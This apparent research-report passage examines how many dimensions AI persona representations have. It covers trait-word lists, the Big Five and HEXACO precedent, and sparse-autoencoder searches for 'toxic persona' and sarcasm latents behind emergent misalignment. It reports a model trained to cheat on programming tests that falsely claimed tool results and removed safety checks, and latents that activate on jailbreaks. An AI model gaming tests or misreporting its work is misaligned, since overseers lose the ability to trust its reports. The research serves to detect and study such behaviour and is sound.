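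A very short list also limits how many dimensions a study can find. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) used eight persona vectors to study how models reason and found effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74. Effective rank is another estimate of how many directions a set of vectors uses. It could not have exceeded eight here, and values this low suggest that the personas overlap.

With hundreds of vectors this ceiling is less of a problem, and what matters more is how the entries are distributed. A common measure of effective dimension is the *participation ratio*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

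PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio is exactly k when k components have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 when one component has nearly all the variance. Unlike the number of components needed to explain 70 percent of the variance, it doesn't require a threshold.

Suppose a model's dispositions vary along 20 dimensions, with equal variance on each. Each component then has 5 percent of the variance, so it takes 14 to reach 70 percent, and the participation ratio is 20. Now suppose 80 percent of the variance in the listed traits is spread evenly over four of those dimensions, and the remaining 20 percent is spread evenly over the other 16. Each of the four then has 20 percent of the variance, and each of the 16 has 1.25 percent. The number of components needed to reach 70 percent falls from 14 to 4. The participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the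 squared shares, falls from 20 to 1/(4 × 0.2² + 16 × 0.0125²), or about 6.2.

Near-synonyms alone can produce these figures. Suppose a list has 160 words whose vectors all have the same length. Four dimensions have 32 words each, half for one end and half for the other, and another 16 dimensions have only two words each, a term and its opposite. The first four dimensions then have 128 of the 160 words, or 80 percent. The analysis therefore suggests that four dimensions are enough, even though the list has words for all 20. Leaving out the 32 words for the other 16 dimensions would lower the participation ratio only from 6.2 to 4.

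People probably have more words for the differences they often need to talk about. Many English words describe how warm or hostile someone is, and few describe, say, whether someone's confidence depends on the format of the question. A researcher who samples evenly from trait words will therefore over-represent the dispositions that have many words for them.

### Why the true number could be lower

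The true *rank*, the number of dimensions with any variance, is at least as high as the measured rank, because adding a direction that the list omitted can raise the rank but never lower it. The true effective dimension, however, can be higher or lower than the measured one.

Suppose researchers use a list to find two directions, each with variance 1. The participation ratio is 2²/2, or 2. They then discover an omitted direction, at right angles to both, with variance 10. The rank rises from 2 to 3, but the participation ratio falls to 12²/102, or about 1.4, because the new direction accounts for most of the variance. The number of components needed to explain 70 percent of the variance also falls, from two to one.

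More generally, if the variances already found add up to S and have a participation ratio of P, adding a perpendicular direction lowers the participation ratio whenever its variance is greater than

2S / (P − 1)

This threshold is 4 in the example. With 20 equal directions of variance 1, it is 40/19 (about 2.1), so one omitted direction with a little over twice the variance of each of the others would be enough.

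Lu and colleagues used single questions in a chat. A model's behavior might differ more between chatting and working alone on a long task than it does between chat characters. If so, a fuller survey would show one dominant dimension, with the chat personas as small variations around it. Their survey would then have overestimated the effective dimension and missed the most important direction.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that measurement error can also make the count of dimensions too high or too low. Noise raises the participation ratio because it adds a little variance in every direction. Suppose the true vectors vary along two directions, with variance 10 on each, and noise adds 0.01 to the variance in each of 5,000 directions. Given enough vectors, the measured participation ratio would be about 24 instead of 2. Lu and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging over many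 responses.

A small sample has the opposite effect because it makes the variances look more unequal than they are. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call the participation ratio highly biased for small samples and offer a corrected version, which recovered the right answer on artificial data with a known dimension. Such corrections estimate the dimension of the population the sample came from, so if that population is the characters that Claude and a few researchers thought of, a better estimate still describes only those characters.

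The participation ratio is more useful for comparing models on one fixed list. Qin and colleagues found that it rose from 3.4 to 4.4 between a small and a larger Qwen model, and from 5.0 to 8.6 between two Llama models. The models in each pair differ in more than size, but they were tested on the same list, so the list can't explain the increases. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of a Qwen3 model in a similar way and found that the one trained on insecure code represented the same persona prompts with fewer effective directions. But a fixed list can still mislead, because training could reduce a model's variety among the listed personas while increasing it among dispositions outside the list.

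### What hundreds of words do show

The low counts are still informative. English speakers treat "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" as different traits, and a person can easily be one without the others. If a model had unrelated directions for 240 such words, the analysis would have found them, but most of the variation fell along four to seven components. Repetition in the list can concentrate the variance, but it would take a great deal of it to reduce 240 unrelated directions to four.

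The low count does not depend on the words Claude suggested, because it also appears with a list from a very different source. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* took its 385 traits from an online quiz in which volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". The variance shares given earlier for its leading components imply a participation ratio between about 4.4 and 5.4.

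That study also checked whether near-synonyms explained its main result, a correlation of 0.765 between how traits relate to each other in the model and in human ratings. The researchers grouped traits that people rated almost interchangeably and removed every comparison within a group. This removed about a fifth of the comparisons, but the correlation fell only to 0.708, so near-synonyms explain little of the match with human judgement. The check did not test the number of dimensions, so near-synonyms could still have increased the variance of the leading components.

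I think the evidence supports a claim about the region that these words cover:

 when a model enacts characters that people have names for, most of the variation falls along a few directions. Even there, a few directions don't capture everything that matters. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant along their axis, yet the demon role led to more harmful responses.

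"The Assistant Axis" acknowledges that its set of roles is probably incomplete and likely misses some dimensions. It adds that the low number of dimensions suggests that the ones it found are at least important. The steering results support that claim, but the low count does not, because a narrower list of roles would usually have produced an even lower count.

### Which checks help

Researchers could test the components by extracting them from 180 of the 240 traits and measuring how much of the variance in the other 60 those components capture. A high share would show that the components aren't peculiar to the words that produced them. But if the researchers choose the 60 at random, both groups will lack the same kinds of traits. In the example with 160 words, the four main components would capture about 80 percent of the variance in a typical held-out group, although the model has 20 equally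 important dimensions.

Holding out a whole category is a harder test. One could extract components from the human roles alone and see how well they capture ghost, hive and leviathan. Another option is to measure how much of the variation among one study's 75 social roles falls within the leading components from the other's 275 characters. A low share would show that the list of 275 had missed something, and would give some idea of how quickly new lists add new directions.

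Sampling trait words at random addresses a different problem, the influence of the researcher's own taste. Personality psychologists have already compiled large lists to sample from. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) started from 2,818 trait adjectives, more than ten times as many as the 240 traits. A random sample from such a list would be harder to tilt toward an expected result, but it would still have more words for some dispositions than for others.

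Researchers could correct for this by giving less weight to words with many near-synonyms. They should judge similarity from human ratings, because using the model's own vectors would remove the overlap they set out to measure and raise the effective dimension for any model.

A language model can write a longer and stranger list than most people would, including roles such as "egregore" that few researchers would think of. But the model learned its vocabulary from human text, and people still decide when the list is good enough. Asking for descriptions without requiring names would probably help more. This could add many dispositions that can be described, but it would still miss any that are left undescribed.

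One statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed is the Good–Turing estimate. If an ecologist catches 200 butterflies, and ten of them are the only ones of their species in the sample, the method estimates that the next butterfly has about a 5 percent chance of belonging to a new species. It relies on rare species sometimes turning up once, so it can't account for species that fly only at night if the ecologist collects only by day. Those species can't enter the sample, so they don't affect the number that appear once.

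The same applies to a list of traits. Two models could respond identically to every prompt the list could ever produce, even if the second had ten extra dispositions that none of those prompts brings out. Both would yield the same vectors, so no calculation on the vectors could tell them apart, and adding more words from the same source wouldn't help. Assuming that the missing dispositions lie along the same few directions as the listed ones would be circular, because the count was supposed to establish that.

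## The Big Five and the sixth factor: a precedent from personality psychology

Psychologists had the same problem with lists of words for human personality. By the 1990s most accepted that personality varies along five broad dimensions, a result that came largely from analyses of English trait words. Studies in other languages then found a sixth dimension, which runs from honest and modest to greedy and sly. The early English studies had left out many of the words that might have revealed it.

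### From a dictionary to five factors

The *lexical hypothesis* is that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most in their dealings with each other. Francis Galton had a similar idea in 1884, when he consulted a dictionary and estimated that it contained about a thousand words for character. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) divides the hypothesis into two claims. One is that the most distinctive and widespread attributes tend to acquire single words. The other is that more important attributes take up more of the language. If the second claim is right, a large group of near-synonyms is a sign of importance, whereas the previous section treated it as a distortion.

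A dictionary also makes sampling easier because it has a finite number of words. The number of possible questionnaire questions is unlimited, so nobody can draw a representative sample of them. In 1936 Allport and Odbert searched an unabridged Webster's for every term that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, and found 17,953. They set aside temporary states such as "frantic", judgements such as "worthy", and words with little connection to personality, such as "lean".

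In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced what was left to 35 variables, mainly because analysing more would have taken too long by hand. Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, describes the steps:

| Researchers | Step | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Allport and Odbert | Collected words that distinguish people | 17,953 words |
| Allport and Odbert | Kept words for stable tendencies | 4,504 words |
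| Cattell | Grouped words with similar meanings | 160 clusters |
| Cattell | Merged clusters, using ratings that 100 people gave each other | 67 clusters |
| Cattell | Kept clusters that other published studies supported | 35 variables |
| Tupes and Christal | Analysed eight sets of ratings on 22 or more of these variables | 5 factors |

The last step used *factor analysis*, a method related to principal component analysis that summarizes many correlated ratings with a few underlying factors. If people rated as more talkative also tend to be rated as more energetic, one factor can represent both traits.

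Cattell found 11 factors in one study and 12 in another, but Donald Fiske, using 22 of Cattell's variables with simpler wording, kept finding five. In 1961 Tupes and Christal, who worked for the US Air Force, suspected that the methods of analysis explained the difference. Cattell had allowed his factors to correlate with each other, and Fiske had not. Tupes and Christal applied Fiske's approach to eight datasets, including some of Cattell's, and found five strong factors in all but one.

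Psychologists now call these factors extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and openness, and refer to them together as the "Big Five". Openness has also been called "culture" and "intellect". As John, Naumann and Soto (2008) explain in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, the name refers to how broad each factor is and doesn't mean that five traits are enough to describe a person.

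All eight datasets used Cattell's variables, so their agreement couldn't show whether those variables had left anything out. Warren Norman's 1963 study, which made the five factors widely known, had a similar weakness. He chose the four rating scales that he thought best represented each factor, and his analysis found the same five.

### Block's criticism and the replies

Jack Block made this kind of objection in a 1995 critique of the Big Five. He pointed out that changing the variables in a factor analysis can change the factors, and that several studies supporting the five factors had used variables derived from Cattell's. He also objected that no theory explained why there should be five. Other critics doubted that science should rely on ordinary language at all. Johnson, who reviews the debate, notes that everyday experience once led people to count whales as fish and bats as birds.

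Lewis Goldberg had already looked for the Big Five in a much longer list of trait words. Norman had sorted trait terms from the dictionary into 75 categories of meaning. Goldberg asked people to rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, combined the ratings within each of Norman's categories, and analysed the totals. He found the five factors again, and they hardly changed when he extracted more. He got similar results from 475 common adjectives in 131 groups of close synonyms. These results are good evidence that the five factors don't depend on Cattell's 35 variables, but they don't show that there are only five.

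Johnson answers the criticism that the Big Five lacks a theory by saying that sciences often describe patterns first and explain them later. He also argues that researchers can study how people perceive each other's personalities without knowing what inside a person produces those personalities. This defence makes the Big Five a more modest claim, because factors in people's ratings may partly reflect how the raters think.

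Saucier directly tested how the choice of words affects the number of factors. He took 500 of the most familiar English adjectives for people and had 15 judges sort them into dispositions, temporary states, social evaluations and physical appearance. He analysed 700 adults' ratings of themselves and 201 ratings of acquaintances. The disposition words alone gave the Big Five. The wider set kept those five and added two stable factors, one for attractiveness and one resembling Negative Valence, which covers words such as "evil" and "vicious". The people and their ratings were the same in both analyses, so the choice of words must have changed the number of factors, as Block had argued.

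Researchers in the tradition that began with Allport and Odbert usually left out words like "evil" because these seemed to be judgements rather than descriptions. Yet evil was one of the three traits Chen and colleagues focused on in their work on persona vectors. If they had chosen their traits from a standard psychological list, they might not have looked for it.

Random sampling did not remove the problem either. In 1987 Tellegen and Waller selected dictionary pages at random, took a suitable adjective from each, and found seven factors. Saucier objects that familiar words for people are bunched on a few pages, for instance under "self-" and "un-", so sampling by page misses many of them and picks up obscure ones such as "rhadamanthine" and "tenebrous".

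### A sixth factor from other languages

The five factors fitted early studies in German and Dutch fairly well. In 1994, researchers studying Hungarian trait words extracted five factors but did not find all of the Big Five among them, and their results suggested a structure with six. Studies in Italian, French and Korean gave similar results. In 2004, Ashton, Lee and colleagues compared eight studies in seven languages (Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish) and concluded that much the same six factors appeared in all of them.

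They called the new factor Honesty-Humility. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, found that "honest" appeared on it most consistently, followed by "sincere" and "hypocritical", then "loyal", "conceited" and "greedy". The resulting model, HEXACO, also rearranges some of the Big Five. For example, it places anger under low agreeableness, while many versions of the Big Five place it under neuroticism.

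Ashton and Lee believe that the researchers who discovered the Big Five would have found all six factors if they had used larger sets of words from several languages. *On the Curious History of the Big Six* identifies adjectives that ten judges considered highly relevant to morality and traces what happened to them in English and German studies up to 1993. In those studies, researchers had left out some or all of the words about ethics, integrity and honesty, which made a factor built from those words harder to find.

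But missing words can't be the whole explanation, because the same 1,710 English adjectives have produced both five factors and six. Goldberg first found five, possibly because he combined the adjectives into categories before the analysis. When Ashton, Lee and Goldberg reanalyzed the set, they found six factors much like those in the other languages. Even a list that contains the right words may therefore fail to reveal a disposition if researchers merge those words with others first. In *The HEXACO personality factors in the indigenous personality lexicons*, Lee and Ashton later recovered six factors from 449 English adjectives chosen by how often people use them to describe personality.

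Each research team studying another language also chose its own rules for which words to include, and John and colleagues describe how much these rules mattered. The Dutch team excluded words for intellect and talent and found a fifth factor about being unconventional, while the German team included such words and found a fifth factor of intellect. One Italian team followed the Dutch rules and found a fifth factor similar to the Dutch one. A second Italian team started from the same vocabulary as the first but found different factors.

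### Three, five or six

Psychologists still disagree about whether the sixth factor replicates. To compare factors from two languages, they match up words with the same meaning and calculate a congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly word i is associated with each of the two factors. The congruence is the cosine from the earlier sections, so 1 means the factors are identical apart from scale. Saucier reports an average congruence of about 0.75 for six-factor structures from 13 studies, and about the same for similar comparisons of five-factor structures. By this measure, the sixth factor adds information without making the structure less stable, but neither structure replicates especially well.

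*Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2010) compared 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages and concluded that only three factors replicate, which would rule out both the Big Five and HEXACO. Ashton and Lee objected, and the original team defended its conclusion in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010). Saucier's review of studies in 16 languages found that structures with only one or two factors replicate most easily.

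Some of the disagreement between languages may come from translation. John and colleagues give the example of the Italian word *frizzante*, which researchers translated as "sparkling". An English reader might expect it to be grouped with intellect, but in Italian it is grouped with extraversion and probably means something closer to "bubbly". Errors like this lower the measured congruence between languages even if the underlying factors are the same.

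The number of factors also depends on how much detail researchers want. In English ratings, *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* found that a single component mostly separated desirable from undesirable traits. Emotional stability appeared as a separate dimension only with four components, and openness only with five. From the same ratings, a researcher who stopped at one component could conclude that personality varies mainly between good and bad, while one who stopped at five would get something close to the Big Five.

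Many defenders of the Big Five accept that honesty matters but consider it part of agreeableness. Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020) describes a journal issue in which prominent psychologists defended the five-factor model against Ashton and Lee, and criticizes the exchange for offering no empirical way to settle the matter. One possible test is whether the extra factor, which the early lists had obscured, improves predictions. In a 2019 meta-analysis of misconduct at work, Pletzer and colleagues found that the six HEXACO scales accounted for 32 percent of the variation in people's self-reports, compared with 23 percent for the Big Five.

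DeYoung raised a different objection in 2010. People use language mainly for social purposes, so it may contain too many words for social traits, and these could produce an extra factor. Ashton and Lee replied that nobody knows how many such words there ought to be. If so, a bias would be hard to measure, but it could still exist. They also asked why the surplus would produce this particular factor, when it might just as well have split extraversion in two.

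Ashton and Lee give a more useful answer to a related objection, that Honesty-Humility comes only from a cluster of near-synonyms. If it did, its words should correlate unusually strongly with one another, and so be unusually closely tied to the factor. They report that these words are no more closely tied to Honesty-Humility than other factors' words are to their own factors. Researchers could check the components from trait vectors in the same way, using human ratings of similarity.

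### Searches that start elsewhere

Personality questionnaires use whole sentences and often come from psychological theories, but their support for the Big Five is less independent than this suggests. Costa and McCrae, who developed the best-known five-factor questionnaire, began with clusters from a questionnaire that Cattell had based on his word list. They first measured neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and added agreeableness and conscientiousness after seeing how closely their system resembled three of the Big Five.

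Starting from behaviour would avoid relying on the dictionary, but it raises the sampling problem again. Ashton and Lee doubt that recordings of what people do could yield a single best structure, because nobody knows how to choose a representative set of behaviours. Sampling is in some ways easier with a language model, since researchers can record everything it writes and give it the same task many times, but they still have to choose the tasks.

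A third approach derives the structure of personality traits from text. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) used language models to measure how similar trait adjectives are to one another, without asking people to rate anyone. For a set of 435 adjectives, the first three factors resembled those from human surveys, with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. The overall structure was similar with sets of 1,710 and 18,000 words, and with different models. But neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

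This is another reason to be careful with low counts from trait vectors. Language models represent much of the structure of human trait words even when nobody asks them to play a character. If the vectors for "kind" and "generous" point the same way, the model might tend to be kind and generous together, or it might only have learned that people use the words together. Probably both are true to some extent, since a model that plays a kind character has to draw on what it has learned about kind people.

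### How well the vocabulary fits a language model

The lexical hypothesis is much less plausible for models than for people. People have been describing each other for many thousands of years but have been describing chatbots for only a few years, so new words have had little time to develop. The number of words for a trait also doesn't show how much it matters in a model. For example, a model that gives more cautious medical advice in Spanish than in English could affect millions of users, but people have rarely needed a word for the same tendency in a neighbour.

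On the other hand, models learn from text in which people use human trait words and describe the behaviour that goes with them. Developers also use words such as "helpful" and "honest" to describe how they want a model to behave. This vocabulary may therefore fit the characters a model learned from text better than it would fit another kind of machine. There is less reason to expect it to fit tendencies produced by reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not people have a word for it.

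The evidence from models' behaviour is thin. The closest equivalent to a human personality survey is the questionnaire search in *Persona Cartography*. None of its four factors is a Big Five factor, although the one named Tone may overlap with agreeableness. This suggests the main differences between a model's conversations need not match those between people. But the researchers could name all four factors in plain English.

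The human studies also help in interpreting the low counts, because psychologists who speak of five or six factors have always understood that much else varies too. In ratings on single English adjectives, six factors typically account for about a quarter of the variance, and it would take about 40 to account for half. Lu and colleagues needed at most 19 components to account for 70 percent of the variance in their role vectors. The two figures are not directly comparable, because single ratings are noisy and Lu and colleagues averaged over many responses.

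Psychologists have spent decades studying longer lists of trait words and more languages, and they still disagree over whether human personality has three, five, six or seven broad factors. None of the main proposals has dozens. If models are similar, adding more trait words may reveal only a few more broad dimensions, though one of them could matter as much as honesty does. But Honesty-Humility was what this report calls an unlisted disposition. English, Hungarian and Korean already had words for honesty, which is why comparing languages could reveal the factor. The same comparison would not reveal a disposition that no language has a word for.

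## Persona latents in GPT-4o: a dictionary search after harmful fine-tuning

A search that starts from a model's activations instead of words might reveal a disposition that no language has a word for. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on harmful answers and compared the activity of 2.1 million latents before and after. The latents that best explained the model's new behaviour looked like characters, one toxic and several sarcastic. The search found sarcasm without using a list of traits, but people had defined the behaviour it was meant to explain.

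That behaviour was *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in the insecure-code experiment described earlier. According to Nadaf, their model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model therefore seems to learn from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

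Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and maths. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment may be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the retrained o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

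### Training the dictionary

The sparse autoencoder was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as the model processed about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It learned to reconstruct each token's activations using only 64 of its 2.1 million latents. Its training used no trait names or labels for harmful text, so this was the stage least affected by human categories.

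People still chose the layer and the training text. Wang and colleagues used pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, trained smaller dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare kinds of training text. In their preliminary results, a dictionary trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than those trained on text that included chats. A dictionary may also lack a latent for a direction that the model uses, and later stages of the search cannot recover it.

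### Ranking the latents that became more active

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent i, they calculated

Δᵢ = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

The researchers averaged this change over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, about one in 2,100. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

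The prompts introduced human categories into this search. They mostly concern health, unethical advice, opinions, dangerous activities and power. A disposition that appears only when a model translates long documents would probably not affect the ranking. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) has the same restriction because it used the same 44 prompts to look for latents that cause misalignment.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the prompts mattered by repeating the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the prompts. The toxic latent and the three main sarcastic ones stayed in the top 100. An auditor could have found them without knowing which questions would expose the misbehaviour, if they had the training data and examined each latent in turn. But this check changed only the ranking step, and the researchers say they do not know how well the next stage, steering, would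 work without a known behaviour to measure.

They also ranked latents only by how much their activity increased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the researchers named it the "assistant persona" latent. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that were best at reducing misalignment caused little of it when weakened in the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, so a search for latents that cause it would tend to miss them.

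### Selecting latents by a misalignment score

The researchers next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at the same strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tried each at 15 strengths, and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. For the final set, they selected the ten latents with the strongest effects at these settings. Steering away from these latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

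| Stage | Latents remaining | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Train the dictionary | 2.1 million | Accurate reconstruction from few latents |
| Compare the models | 1,000 | Increase in activity on 44 prompts |
| Steer at a fixed strength | 40 | Misalignment score |
| Steer at an adjusted strength | 10 | Misalignment score, with a limit on incoherence |

The misalignment score, which people defined, counts answers that show an intent to harm or control humans, or that promote illegal or unethical actions. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only grades of 4 and 5 counted. The researchers replaced refusals, off-topic answers and harmless absurd ones with newly sampled answers. A latent that made the model stubborn would have scored close to zero and dropped out. So would one that made it change the subject whenever a certain topic came up, because the grader would have marked those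 answers as off-topic.

A latent for a disposition without a name could pass this kind of selection if it also made the model endorse crimes. But the search could find such a disposition only through a side effect that people already knew how to measure.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the choice of score affects which latents the search finds. They trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It scored zero on the main measure of misalignment, but was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks. When they repeated the search with scores for these behaviours, they found a "deception" latent and a "description of crimes" latent, neither among the original ten. Steering with the toxic latent did not increase the false claims about tools. The training data and prompts also differed, so the change of scores may not fully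 explain the different results.

Ranking by activity can also discard latents that do affect the measured behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause anything. They instead estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

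Here d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activation and ā is its average activation. The gradient g measures how the loss, a penalty that is lower when the answer is more probable, changes with the activation. If a latent is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, its contribution is 0.6. A latent that is 10 units above average but has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, although a ranking by activity might put it first.

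They applied the formula to 35 pairs of answers, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. More of the top 100 latents affected misalignment than when they ranked latents by change in activity. The top latent, which they called "provocative", also ranked first in a separate search for the cause of inappropriate agreement with users. Their method is better at explaining a known behaviour, but it depends even more on knowing the behaviour in advance, because somebody must sort the answers before the ranking begins.

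### The toxic persona and the other nine

To interpret the ten latents, Wang and colleagues read examples of the web pages and chats that activated each one most strongly, and also had OpenAI's o3 model write descriptions. The table lists the latents in order of their effect on misalignment, with their places in both rankings.

| Label | Rank on the training data | Rank on the 44 prompts |
|---|---|---|
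| Toxic persona | 58 | 10 |
| Sarcastic advice | 73 | 89 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 45 | 31 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 47 | 55 |
| "What not to do" | 795 | 340 |
| Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 | 274 |
| Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 | 401 |
| Understatement | 322 | 249 |
| Scathing review | 316 | 269 |
| First-person narrative | Below 1,000 | 573 |

The toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to adopt a character without rules. When a random jailbreak of this type was compared with a random harmless prompt, the latent was more active on the jailbreak about 96 percent of the time. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The researchers concluded that it represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. They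 also found that steering with it made the wrong advice in the training data more probable, which would explain why training on that data strengthens it.

The sarcasm latents are better evidence that a dictionary can reveal something its users weren't looking for. Sarcasm was not among the seven traits for which Chen and colleagues extracted persona vectors, and the misalignment score excluded answers that were sarcastic but harmless. This part of the search therefore found what this report calls an unlisted disposition, one outside the usual seed lists, although English already had a word for it.

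Some of the other labels are less informative. "Miscellaneous fiction and narration" describes the texts that activate a latent, but it doesn't explain why strengthening that latent makes GPT-4o misbehave. People can nearly always find some description for a set of texts, so if a latent also carried a disposition with no name, they might not notice that a label based on its texts had left the disposition out.

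Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found another reason not to rely on the texts alone. For each of 23 latents that could cause misalignment in open models, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the latent most. The latent became more active in 21 cases. But in their tests, training on human-written documents did not reliably produce misaligned answers that were also coherent, even after they rewrote the documents as answers to questions. Training on new answers that a language model wrote on the same themes did produce such answers, at rates of up to about 10 percent.

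The ten latents caused different kinds of misalignment. On a broader set of 179 prompts, the toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal actions but not to make more factual errors, while the "sarcasm and satire" latent could cause factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any single latent. A single misalignment score therefore combined several dispositions that a search using only that score could not have separated.

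The toxic persona latent also worked as a detector, as the change in its activity perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across the synthetic datasets. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code data. The latent's activity also rose in the model trained to cheat on programming tests, so it can give some warning of behaviour that it was not selected to detect. But the latent was not very active in some models that were trained on human-written answers and gave misaligned answers as they became incoherent, so it seems to detect only one common route to bad behaviour.

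### The latents that moved without causing misalignment

Nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent but did not make the final ten. Wang and colleagues focused on the ten, so their results give little evidence about what the other 990 candidates do. Some may have had no effect on behaviour, while others may have had effects that the score did not measure.

Vetter and colleagues add detail from four open models made by Meta, Alibaba and Google. They compared models trained on subtly harmful answers with models trained on good answers about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would largely cancel out. Of the 200 latents that increased most, the majority seemed unrelated to alignment and appeared to represent things like conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens.

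The researchers then chose 126 latents across the four models, mostly because their descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The size of a latent's increase did not predict how much misalignment it caused when used for steering.

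They also steered with 50 latents chosen at random from the same top 200 in each model. In the three models for which they give averages, the random latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. This is good evidence that most of the latents that moved don't cause misalignment. They may still have other effects, because the grader scored the steered answers only for alignment and coherence. For example, a latent labelled "conversation structure" might make a model end every answer by leaving the decision to the user, a disposition that neither score would measure. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that choosing latents by their descriptions may overlook some that matter.

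Arditi and Chen selected latents less strictly. In Llama and a small Qwen model, they began with the 200 latents most similar to the overall shift in activations after training on bad medical advice. They then used automatic descriptions, a multiple-choice test of misalignment and their own judgement to pick ten from each model. One of the Llama latents represents nonsense. Strengthening it led the model to advise someone who wanted quick money to fold a paper clip 17 times. Wang and colleagues' grader would probably have marked that answer as absurd and discarded it.

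The ten Llama latents had cosines between 0.08 and 0.13 with the overall shift. If they were at right angles to one another, they would together account for about 11 percent of its squared length. Removing the ten latents from each model reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it. The researchers were surprised that many of the latents also became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though usually by less. They suggest, with very low confidence, that post-training suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning partly reverses the suppression.

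### Do harmful datasets lead to the same direction?

The idea that personas vary along few dimensions would gain support if every kind of harmful training moved models along one direction. Several studies have found evidence for this. Soligo and colleagues reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets. Nadaf found a cosine of 0.90 between directions in separately trained models, compared with 0.11 by chance. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, which move information between tokens. Three of the five most important heads were the same in models trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

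Nadaf's models were trained on the same three kinds of advice, which have a similar format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement extends to insecure code. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Format seems to matter as well as subject. In a Qwen model, rewriting the bad medical advice as code produced a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

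The directions also had different effects in steering experiments. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, in which the insecure-code model had the most unusual combination of active latents and the most unusual misbehaviour. Eight of the nine models in their ranking were trained on advice, so the ranking may favour latents that matter for advice.

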